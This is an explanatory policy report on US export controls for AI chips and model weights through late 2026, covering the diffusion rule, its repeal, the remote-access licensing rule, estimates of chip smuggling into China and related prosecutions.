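Suppose a cloud company in Warsaw wants 1,000 H100s. Their combined TPP is 15.8 million, which is within the annual allowance, so nobody has to apply for a licence. The company must, however, buy directly from the exporter rather than through a distributor, and certify that it has not used up its allowance and will not pass the chips to forbidden users. The exporter must notify BIS before shipping, as it must for any order of roughly 200 H100s or more, and send in the certificate within 30 days of the export.

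Later that year the company orders another 10,000 chips. Their combined TPP is 158 million, about a fifth of Poland's allocation, so the exporter must apply for a licence and include the purchase order. BIS will presume approval if enough of the allocation is left. If other Polish buyers have already taken 700 million, the remaining 90 million covers only 5,687 chips, and BIS will refuse the rest under its policy of denial. A licence normally lasts one year, so the company cannot reserve part of the allocation for a data centre it hopes to build in 2027.

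If the company wants 60,000 chips, Poland's entire allocation is too small. It then has three main options:

- **Government agreement.** Poland can promise the United States to protect advanced chips, and BIS can then raise the country's allocation by up to 100 per cent. The Warsaw company still shares the larger total with other buyers.
- **National status.** From the second quarter of 2025, the quota for an approved company is exactly 60,000 chips at BIS's apparent rate of 15,825 each. The company has to meet all the security conditions and give BIS a list of its current and potential customers. It may also need its government's help. One part of the rule says that BIS may seek government assurances before granting national status, while another makes an arrangement between the two governments a condition.
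- **Renting.** An American company with universal status can build the data centre in Poland and rent out its chips. The Warsaw company gets the computing power without owning the hardware.

Renting chips would have been the simplest choice for many companies, but it would have left an American company in control of them. That helps nonproliferation, since one vetted operator is easier to supervise than many small owners, but a government that wanted its own computing power would see it as a drawback.

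### The control on closed weights

BIS also added model weights to its control list for the first time, under ECCN 4E091. The entry covers models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, about 16 times as many as the earlier example of a model with 70 billion weights. BIS set the threshold there because weaker models were already in use worldwide and available from foreign suppliers. Officials from several agencies expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

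BIS would presume denial of license applications from companies headquartered outside the United States and the allied countries. A bank in Zurich, for example, could not have held its own copy of a leading closed model, but it could still have sent questions to the model over the internet, because BIS placed no new restrictions on such access. American and allied companies could store the weights of such a model in middle-group countries if they followed the security rules. For instance, if a thief could copy the weights through a connection within six months, the company had to restrict that connection to a narrow, carefully checked interface.

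BIS also applied the control to models trained abroad if the developer had used chips covered by American export law. It tried to prevent developers from using distillation to stay below the threshold. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by another model, the developer had to count the operations used to generate those data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the operations used to train it counted too. A small model trained on the answers of a large closed one could therefore exceed the threshold even if its own training took relatively few operations.

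None of this applied to open-weight models, however capable. American export rules generally do not cover published information, and BIS kept to that practice. It did not know of any open model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, and it judged the best open models to be less powerful than the best closed ones. It also thought that, for now, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks, because safety researchers, small companies and makers of translation software relied on them. Officials would keep watching and might act if the risks grew.

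Under the exemption, an American developer could have published the weights of a model above the threshold for anyone to download, including in Iran, without a licence. Sending one copy of the same weights to the bank in Zurich would have required a licence, which BIS would presumably have refused. BIS justified its strict policy on weights by warning that a terrorist organisation that obtained them could gain permanent access to everything the model can do. Publication gives terrorists the same access without a theft, yet the rule did not include even a narrow ban on releasing models with an expert virologist's skills, which Hendrycks and his co-authors later proposed.

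BIS also meant to release a closed model from control once an open model was at least as powerful, because nobody would then bother to steal the closed one. But the rule's detailed wording compares models by training operations instead of abilities, so a closed model trained with a lot of computing power could stay under control after a better open model had appeared. Either way, the control could delay the spread of a dangerous ability only until someone published a model that had it. In Helen Toner's terms, BIS had chosen a frontier target, which suited its aim of keeping China from the newest American models for a while.

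### First reactions

Supporters defended the rule mainly as a way to stay ahead of China. In a submission to BIS, Anthropic argued that the rule would widen America's lead in computing power, keep China away from powerful AI infrastructure and let the United States set standards for the technology. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework* explains that the focus is on chips because every major AI company is short of computing power to train models and serve customers, so whoever controls the supply of chips can influence where advanced AI develops.

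Others were struck by how far BIS had gone. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) ranks the rule among the Biden administration's most ambitious economic and technological policies. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Harithas (2025) compares the three groups to train passengers, with the allies in first class, the middle group stuck in coach and the embargoed states without a ticket. Harithas accepts that the United States needed to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. But a policy that had earlier targeted China and a few other states now limited how many chips most of the world could buy.

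Governments in the middle group objected to being treated as a risk. On the day of the announcement, the European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič expressed concern that the rule restricted only some EU members and said that selling chips to the whole EU was in America's interest. The Polish government also protested. The EU's single market gave them a practical argument. Goods move from Germany to Poland without customs checks, so BIS would have had to rely on exporters' records and buyers' promises to enforce different limits in the two countries.

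Nvidia called the rule misguided and said it would weaken American competitiveness. Oracle, which rents out computing power, also attacked the rule. Nvidia and other American suppliers had a great deal of revenue at stake. SemiAnalysis doubted that Western customers would buy enough chips to replace the lost sales, because the price of H100s was already falling sharply. It added that Nvidia earned less from the chips it could still sell freely, such as the H20.

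Chipmakers and middle-group governments also warned that buyers who could not get enough American chips would turn to Chinese ones. In early 2025 this was mainly a risk for later years, because China could not make enough advanced chips for its own companies. But data centres take years to plan, so a government that expected to hit its limit in 2027 had a reason to look for another supplier early. Such governments also had little hope of better treatment under the rule. According to Rhodium Group, a country that aligned its export controls with America's could at most double its allocation, and BIS offered no procedure for joining the allied list.

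## Why was the diffusion rule dropped, and which rules apply now?

BIS abandoned the diffusion rule on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, but the text stayed in the regulations until BIS formally repealed it on 19 November 2026. The repeal ended the country quotas and the control on model weights. Buyers in most countries can now order AI chips without a licence. The repeal also restricted how much computing power companies based in arms-embargoed states can rent abroad, so those companies face tighter rules than before.

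### The withdrawal of May 2025

The Trump administration said it dropped the rule mainly because it would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with other governments, according to the law firm Steptoe. The harm to relations is easier to support, since the European Commission and Poland had already complained. Nobody could measure the effect on innovation, because the rule never operated. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries. Biden's officials had wanted much the same, but the two administrations disagreed over whether to ration chips to about 150 countries to stop leaks to a few.

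BIS issued three guidance documents the same day. One warned companies worldwide that using certain advanced Chinese chips could break American export law, because BIS presumed the chips had been designed or made in violation of that law. The warning partly addressed the fear that buyers who couldn't get enough American chips would turn to Chinese ones. Another document listed eleven warning signs of diversion.

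The third document said that a company might need a licence to supply chips to a data centre, or to help in other ways, if it knew that this would be used to train an AI model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in a D:5 country or Macau. As Steptoe explains, "knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking questions. BIS also threatened to put foreign companies that trained such models on its Entity List, even if they had broken no rule. The list restricts exports to the companies on it.

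This guidance addresses the worries of nonproliferation advocates more directly than the quotas did, because it depends on what the buyer intends to do. It is also hard to apply. A seller may notice that a customer works for an army, but a Chinese company training a general model for programmers and students has no need to mention weapons, and the model may still help with weapons work.

### Non-enforcement and repeal

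A regulation remains law until the agency changes it, normally by publishing another rule in the Federal Register. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, it only said how it would use its discretion. The same administration or a later one could have started enforcing the rule without writing anything new. In early 2026, law firms were still reminding their clients that the rule remained law.

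BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinds the diffusion rule and confirms that BIS never enforced it. Like the diffusion rule, it is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, before public comment. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise the details.

The long interval caused trouble because the diffusion rule had rewritten and moved older controls as well as adding quotas. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), it was unclear after May 2025 which of these changes were still valid. The most serious confusion concerned the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

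### Licences for H200s in January 2026

Before that confusion peaked, BIS relaxed its policy towards China itself. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips exported to China and Macau. The change covered chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, which has the same processing power as the H100 but more memory. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained under the presumption of denial.

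An exporter who wants a licence has to meet several conditions, which the Federal Register (2026) sets out:

- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The sale must not leave American customers short of chips or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve them.
- The recipient must check its own customers, so that forbidden parties do not use the chips remotely.
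- Every shipment has to go through testing in the United States before export.

The law firm Pillsbury adds that the laboratory must be independent of companies based in D:5 countries or Macau, and that it may test a sample from each batch instead of every chip.

The first two conditions mainly protect American buyers and have little to do with security. Under the cap, if Nvidia shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could ship up to 500,000 to China, about ten times what the diffusion rule would have allotted to Poland over three years. BIS would still have to license each sale and could refuse.

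The policy is hard to call nonproliferation in the sense that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use. BIS opened a route for chip sales to China, the embargoed state with the largest AI industry, and kept the presumption of denial for North Korea and Iran. Someone who relies on deterrence to restrain China might accept that, but chips sold to China can also benefit users in the other embargoed states through Chinese open-weight models.

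### The March 2026 draft

In March 2026, news organisations reported on a draft rule that would have replaced the country groups with requirements based on the size of a purchase. The administration withdrew the draft.

A size-based rule would have let officials concentrate on the few orders large enough to train a leading model, since a buyer of 100,000 chips presents different risks from a buyer of eight, wherever they are. It would also have avoided insulting allies by ranking them. But it would have given smugglers a reason to divide a large order among several front companies, as the diffusion rule's licence-free allowance did. The draft's withdrawal left exporters with the old country lists, a suspended worldwide rule and no replacement.

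### The gap for foreign subsidiaries

From November 2023, suppliers needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the chips were going to another country. In January 2025, BIS moved this requirement, for the most powerful class of chips, into the diffusion rule's new worldwide licence requirement. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements.

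Some exporters then had reason to wonder whether the older licence requirement for subsidiaries had been suspended along with the new one. BIS answered on 31 May 2026 that it had not, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The policy of non-enforcement covered only what the diffusion rule had added, and the requirement for subsidiaries predated that rule. A supplier therefore still needed a licence to send chips to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company, but not to an ordinary Malaysian company.

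The number of chips that had gone through the gap is uncertain. Reuters quoted a source in the chip supply chain who put it in the hundreds of thousands (Tolomia, 2026, *The U.S. is closing a loophole*). An anonymous paper circulating in Washington at the time warned that "the floodgates have quietly opened". If 200,000 chips went through and were only as powerful as H100s, they would amount to four times a middle-group country's three-year allocation. If they were Nvidia B200s, they would be equivalent to about 455,000 H100s.

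The figure is uncertain because it comes from one unnamed person, and NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* calls the number unclear. Nvidia told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing for it, because the Commerce Department had already informed it of the requirement by letter. If so, Nvidia, the largest seller, could not have relied on the ambiguity, although server makers and distributors who resell its chips might have. Trump administration officials disputed that there had been any gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. They may have been right about the law, but a requirement does little to restrain exporters who believe it is suspended.

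The guidance let data centres keep using and servicing the chips they already had, until further notice. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, also warned that chipmakers such as TSMC no longer had to look especially hard at whether a customer ordering advanced chips was a front for a Chinese company. BIS rules require a factory to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless it can show otherwise. In November, BIS returned to this issue and reduced the ways a factory can rebut that presumption when the chip's designer comes from one of the countries that need a licence.

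### Renting chips through the cloud

A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could still rent access to one over the internet. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power this way was not an export. The chip stayed where it was, and the customer received only the results. An engineer in Shanghai could therefore train a model on H100s in Malaysia, as long as the work did not fall under other prohibitions, such as those on weapons.

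Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that in August 2026 a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips overseas, after the release of Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice. McQue (2026) describes in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* how pressure grew in November with a controversy over Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of selling Chinese customers remote access to American chips. BIS released its new rule that month. Unusually, BIS (2026) credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council in its announcement.

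The rule uses "super intelligence" chips throughout as a new name for AI chips, because an executive order requires it. The name does not imply that the chips run systems more intelligent than people.

BIS still does not treat every rental as an export. Instead, it controls the chips according to whom the data centre will serve:

1. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau, or to their subsidiaries.
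2. If a data centre takes on such customers after it has received the chips, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, needs a licence.
3. A data centre that already served such customers has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. If it continues without one, it may face restrictions on future chip exports.

BIS will review applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, because it considers them less dangerous.

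"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP (the unit used in the old quotas), or about 758 H100s. At the practical speed assumed earlier, 758 H100s would take about eight months to train the example model with 70 billion weights. They would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the diffusion rule's threshold for controlling weights, so the limit is a serious obstacle to training a leading model.

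Being limited to 758 chips matters less for running a model than for training one. If eight chips can hold a model with a trillion weights, 758 chips can run 94 copies, which would be useful to a team of hackers. A customer could also rent from several companies. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS counts data centres together if they are linked to share work as a single system. Training a model across several sites requires such a link, so those sites would probably fall under the rule. Copies of a finished model don't need to communicate, so they could run at separate sites, which might not be counted together.

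The wording also seems to leave out data centres in the United States. BIS requires a licence when chips leave the country or change hands abroad, and neither happens when a Chinese customer rents a chip housed in Virginia.

Lawyers disagree with BIS about what the law was before November. BIS calls the new control a logical extension of existing ones. Morrison Foerster considers the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals significant but contestable, and Wiley reads the 2009 and 2014 opinions as allowing those rentals. The dispute matters because companies that rented out chips in good faith could now face an investigation.

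John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as closing loopholes that China had exploited for years, in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). BIS mentions weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks among its reasons, but it defines the restricted customers by where their companies are headquartered, and the control does not screen a data centre's customers for terrorists.

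### Five more countries

The November rule also restored the older licence requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. D:1 and D:4 are based on national security and missile concerns, and have included Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. BIS then added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add others.

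American companies building data centres in those five countries do not need the new licence, but the exporter has to report the shipments. The first monthly reporting period began on 1 December (Gayed, 2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*). A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence for chips that an American competitor can install in the same country without one. The diffusion rule had favoured American operators in a similar way.

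BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 similarly holds governments responsible for smugglers on their territory. The Security Council imposed that duty on every state, whereas under the BIS warning the United States alone decides which governments have done too little.

### No separate control on model weights

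The repeal removed the export-control entry for the weights of advanced closed models. BIS did not replace it, so the United States no longer has an export control designed for model weights. Gayed notes that BIS also deleted the definition of "model weights" from its regulations. General embargoes still keep most American technology from countries such as Iran and North Korea, and older rules on weapons and military users can still apply.

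Little changed in practice, because BIS had never enforced the control and companies have commercial reasons to guard their best models. The bank in Zurich from the earlier example could now hold a copy of a leading closed model if the developer agreed to supply one. Keeping weights from terrorists depends mostly on developers' own security and their decisions about what to publish.

### Ordering 10,000 chips in December 2026

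Suppose that several buyers each want 10,000 H200s. Their combined performance is about 158 million TPP, far above the limit for remote access.

| Buyer | Purchase | Rental from a data centre outside the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Company based in North Korea or Iran | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial | Data centre's chips need a licence; wider embargoes also apply |
| Company based in China | Licence needed, with case-by-case review under the January conditions | Data centre's chips need a licence, with case-by-case review |
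| Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Licence needed | Same as for its parent |
| Malaysian company | Licence needed | No licence needed on the customer's account |
| American company in Malaysia | No licence needed, but the exporter must report | No licence needed on the customer's account |
| Polish company | No licence needed | No licence needed on the customer's account |

The cloud company in Warsaw has gained the most from the repeal. It can order 10,000 chips without a quota or a certificate, or even 60,000, which would have exceeded Poland's whole allocation. It may need a licence only if its parent is in an embargoed state or it wants to rent a large number of the chips to customers from such a state. A small company in Singapore now faces stricter rules than it would have under the diffusion rule, which would have let it import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.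 Now even a single server can require a licence.

A private group that orders chips under its own name may be on an American list of terrorists or restricted companies. If it uses a front company in Warsaw, no official has to approve the purchase in advance, and the seller's own checks are the main legal obstacle. The price is a greater obstacle. An eight-chip H100 server cost about $300,000 in 2025, so 10,000 chips would cost about $375 million, before the building and the electricity. Few private groups could pay that, but many criminal organisations could afford a single server. The Chip Security Act addresses the separate problem of where the server goes after its sale.

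## Whom do the chip rules affect in practice?

American controls on AI chips apply to every arms-embargoed state, but they mainly affect Chinese companies and the countries that chips pass through on their way to China. China buys far more AI chips than the other embargoed states, and almost every known smuggling case involves chips bound for China. The best-documented exception is a series of shipments to Russia in 2024.

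### Demand in the embargoed states

Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Chinese companies want more than they can get. Nvidia designed a weakened chip, the H20, to comply with earlier American limits, and China imported almost $18 billion worth before the Commerce Department restricted the chip in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

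Known Russian purchases are far smaller. *How Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips* (Lin, Srivastava and colleagues, Bloomberg, 2024) uses trade data to trace 1,111 Dell servers that an Indian drug company, Shreya Life Sciences, sent to Russia between April and August 2024. The reporters found specifications for 998 of the servers, all with H100 chips. At eight chips per server, that is about 8,000 chips. The buyers were two Russian trading companies, and the servers were worth $300 million, according to The Decoder's *Indian company ships $300 million worth of AI servers to Russia*. Shreya began in Moscow in 1995 distributing medicines and moved into technology in September 2022, according to Euromaidan Press' *Bloomberg* (2024).

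India had not joined the Western sanctions, so the sales broke no Indian law, but American re-export rules still required a licence. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Shreya three days after the Bloomberg article appeared. With 8,000 H100s, a Russian developer could train the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier example in about 23 days, or perform 10²⁶ operations in about a year.

Most of the American technology that Russia is known to smuggle consists of chips much simpler than AI chips. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency counted 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, 72 per cent of them American (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). Most are microcontrollers and similar parts also used in cars and household appliances. Separate American controls cover the sale of these parts to Russia, and the rules on AI chips do not affect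 it.

Iran's and North Korea's stocks of AI chips are much harder to judge, because the main studies of chip smuggling cover only China. The lack of well-known cases could mean that the two governments buy few AI chips, that the controls deter sellers, or that nobody has caught the smugglers. North Korea could pay for many chips. In February 2025 its hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, according to the FBI. That would buy 5,000 eight-chip servers at $300,000 each, or 40,000 H100s. But running them would take more than 50 megawatts, and the country is short of electricity. A seller would also risk prison, so the controls may restrain North Korea even though they rarely lead to a court case.

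### How many chips reach China

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

Epoch's researchers estimated how many chips were smuggled using evidence from both the export side and the receiving side. For the export side, they added up the cases reported by prosecutors and journalists, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this figure to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000.

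On the Chinese side, they multiplied the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell. They assumed that there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and that, for most of the period, each sold about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Chinese law allows dealers to sell the chips, so journalists can find and interview them. The researchers then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, which gave a median of about 700,000. To combine the two estimates, they ran simulations that repeatedly drew random values for every uncertain quantity.

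The least certain quantity is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch assumed a range of 10 to 80 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Suppose that known cases account for 200,000 H100-equivalents that reached China. The total smuggled would be 250,000 if investigators detect 80 per cent of smuggling and two million if they detect 10 per cent.

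In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Tavenner (2026) cites a lower estimate of over 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. It is probably lower because it counts physical chips rather than H100 equivalents. Epoch's median count of physical chips for those years is 466,000, with the computing power of about 663,000 H100s. The second number is higher because many of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models, such as the B200, which counts as more than two H100s.

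| Estimate | Period | Unit | Median | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | Chips | 140,000 | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | H100-equivalents | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | Chips | 466,000 | 211,000–1.1 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | H100-equivalents | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

These estimates agree partly because they share evidence and methods. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100s, although the researchers called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch adapted CNAS's method to estimate dealers' sales. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, also expresses the country's stock in H100-equivalents, and its smuggling estimate starts from CNAS's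 figure for 2024.

Customs records provide more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. But two countries' trade figures rarely match, partly because China attributes imports to the country where they were made, even if they arrive through another.

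None of these totals includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. If Epoch's median is right, the controls have failed to stop many chips, but they have also made chips scarcer and more expensive in China, where smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A smuggler who buys a server for $300,000 could make $150,000 to $300,000 on it, before paying brokers and shippers.

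### From an order to delivery in China

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three men over $2.5 billion of servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro. They were Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Steven Chang, who ran its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, a Taiwanese broker. The prosecutors describe the route as follows:

1. Liaw and Chang had executives at a Southeast Asian company order servers with advanced Nvidia chips. Super Micro would have needed an American licence to sell them to China.
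2. Super Micro assembled the servers, often in the United States, and sent them through its Taiwan site to the Southeast Asian company, as eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* explains.
3. A logistics firm took the servers out of their packaging, put them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.
4. The conspirators filled the gap with thousands of dummy servers, which CFO Dive describes as non-working replicas that they kept for inspections.

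In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at an inspection, but prosecutors say the team was looking at dummies and one auditor was away, staying with a buyer. The night before a Commerce Department inspection that December, a camera recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors also say Sun answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. An inspector who only counts boxes and reads labels can't detect this kind of fraud, which is one reason some lawmakers want chips to report their location.

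The $2.5 billion figure is the value of the servers the Southeast Asian company bought in 2024 and 2025, and it is unclear exactly how many of them reached China. Prosecutors say that most of them did, including about $510 million worth in three weeks of April and May 2025. At the average price Epoch assumes, those $510 million of servers come to about 29,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times the number of H100s known to have gone to Russia through Shreya.

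Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang remains at large in Taiwan, where he lives. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported the Justice Department's view that the scheme became more brazen over time. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia, but Super Micro had broken export rules before, as Fortune (2026) points out, and pleaded guilty in 2006 over computer parts it had sold to Iran.

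In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia employee, over exports of Super Micro servers to China, according to CNA's *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026). The prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips reached China.

A seller's own checks can stop a deal. In October 2023, three other men allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, using false papers and buyers in Thailand as a front. Gerut reports that the order failed because of one company's compliance controls. The group's attempt to buy another 500 servers also failed.

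### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, shows how hard it is to trace a large buyer's chips. It imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025 and may be Southeast Asia's largest buyer, according to press reports cited by C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks. In September 2026 C4ADS published an analysis of the company's ownership, which found a complicated set of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

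Opaque ownership is a warning sign, but it does not show that any chips were smuggled. Bloomberg's reporting, which Epoch used for its estimate, provides more direct evidence. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, more than a third of the total in Epoch's list of known cases. They might be in storage or at other sites, so Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

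*Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Indonesian officials later raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request and found empty server racks. It also reports an allegation that Megaspeed channelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments to Chinese firms. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections.

C4ADS also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, along smaller routes through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. According to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), buyers often hide such chips in large orders for many products.

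### The cost to intermediary countries

American companies are exempt from the licence requirement that BIS introduced in November 2026 for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) warns that the requirement could raise the cost of Thai data centres and favour American cloud firms.

Waiting for a licence can be expensive. Suppose a Malaysian company wants to rent out 1,000 eight-chip servers. At $2 an hour per chip, the servers would bring in $384,000 a day when fully rented. If the licence took three months, the company would lose about $35 million in sales, while an American competitor could install the same servers immediately.

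Malaysia has a lot of this business to protect. By the end of 2024, Super Micro was shipping from a new plant in the southern state of Johor that could produce up to 5,000 server racks a month, according to TrendForce (2025), and Microsoft had announced a $2.2 billion investment in the country. The Malaysian government began tightening its own rules well before the new licence requirement. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, its trade minister said that Washington wanted it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips and that he had formed a task force. That June, according to Fortune (2025), the government looked into a report that Chinese engineers had flown in with hard drives full of training data to build models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres. In July it began requiring permits to export or tranship advanced American AI chips, and in November 2026 it was checking with customs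 officers whether imported chips had left the country.

Singapore has relied on its fraud laws. On 12 November 2026, its prosecutors brought 41 charges against a fifth person in a case involving Nvidia chips (Tan, 2026, *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*). The other four face charges including fraud, and three of them also face money-laundering charges. These laws let Singapore punish people who lie to suppliers about the final buyer without directly enforcing America's export rules. After the new licence requirement appeared, the government defended Singapore as a trusted business hub. Thailand's vice minister for commerce told CNBC that officials would examine data centres more closely because the country did not want to become a hub for sending American goods on to China.

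India has been less accommodating. When the United States sanctioned Shreya and other Indian companies in October 2024, India's foreign ministry said the companies had not broken Indian law, but promised to make firms more aware of export controls. The November 2026 rule does not add India to the countries with a high risk of diversion.

The Gulf states have needed licences for advanced chips since 2023 and have mostly bargained for access. The Emirati AI company G42 said in early 2024 that it had sold its stakes in Chinese companies, and it agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its data centres. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. The controls thus gave Washington a way to loosen Gulf companies' ties with China. David Rybicki, a lawyer who specialises in export enforcement, told Gerut that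 he expects BIS to place agents in the Emirates and Turkey, because controlled goods often pass through both on their way to Russia or China.

### No known terrorist buyer

No terrorist group appears as an actual or would-be buyer of AI chips in Epoch's list of smuggling cases, C4ADS's trade records or the five American prosecutions described by EconoTimes. All five prosecutions, which involve 14 defendants, concern buyers in China. These sources provide limited evidence about terrorists, because the investigators were mainly looking for shipments to China and a purchase of one or two servers would attract little attention.

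Police do sometimes catch armed groups buying other technology. In July 2024, Spanish and German police arrested four men suspected of supplying drone parts to Hezbollah. The simplest explanation for the lack of chip cases is that terrorists have had little reason to buy chips. They can use a commercial AI service or rent a server, whereas a group that wants a drone has to obtain the parts.

### Stated and actual targets

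Officials use a long list of countries partly because chips can be rerouted. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controlled chips only to mainland China, a broker could legally ship them to a neighbouring territory and send them on from there. The BIS rule *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) gives this risk as one reason for extending the controls to Macau. In a similar case in Los Angeles, prosecutors say that exporters labelled shipments for Malaysia or Singapore when neither destination required a licence, so the paperwork looked valid when the goods left the United States.

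Adding a country to the rules makes smuggling harder, but it also burdens honest buyers and encourages smugglers to look for another route. BIS can't know in advance which country they will use next, though it can now add countries quickly.

Restricting China may also be a legitimate aim in itself. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government purchase records and traced a network of 374 companies involved. The buyers included army units and defence universities. The American software company Cadence also admitted that employees had transferred chip-design technology to a Chinese university whose supercomputers, according to the US government, support simulations of nuclear explosions. A government that expects to face China's armed forces has reason to deny them this technology, whether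 or not it regards China as a rogue state.

Critics usually object that officials present a contest with China as a policy against dangerous uses of AI in general. BIS says in its November 2026 rule that it wants to keep "certain foreign actors" from threatening American security, and it mentions weapons of mass destruction, disinformation and the theft of algorithms. Morrison Foerster describes the controls since 2022 as an effort to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies for both civilian and military AI. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security and harming fair competition.

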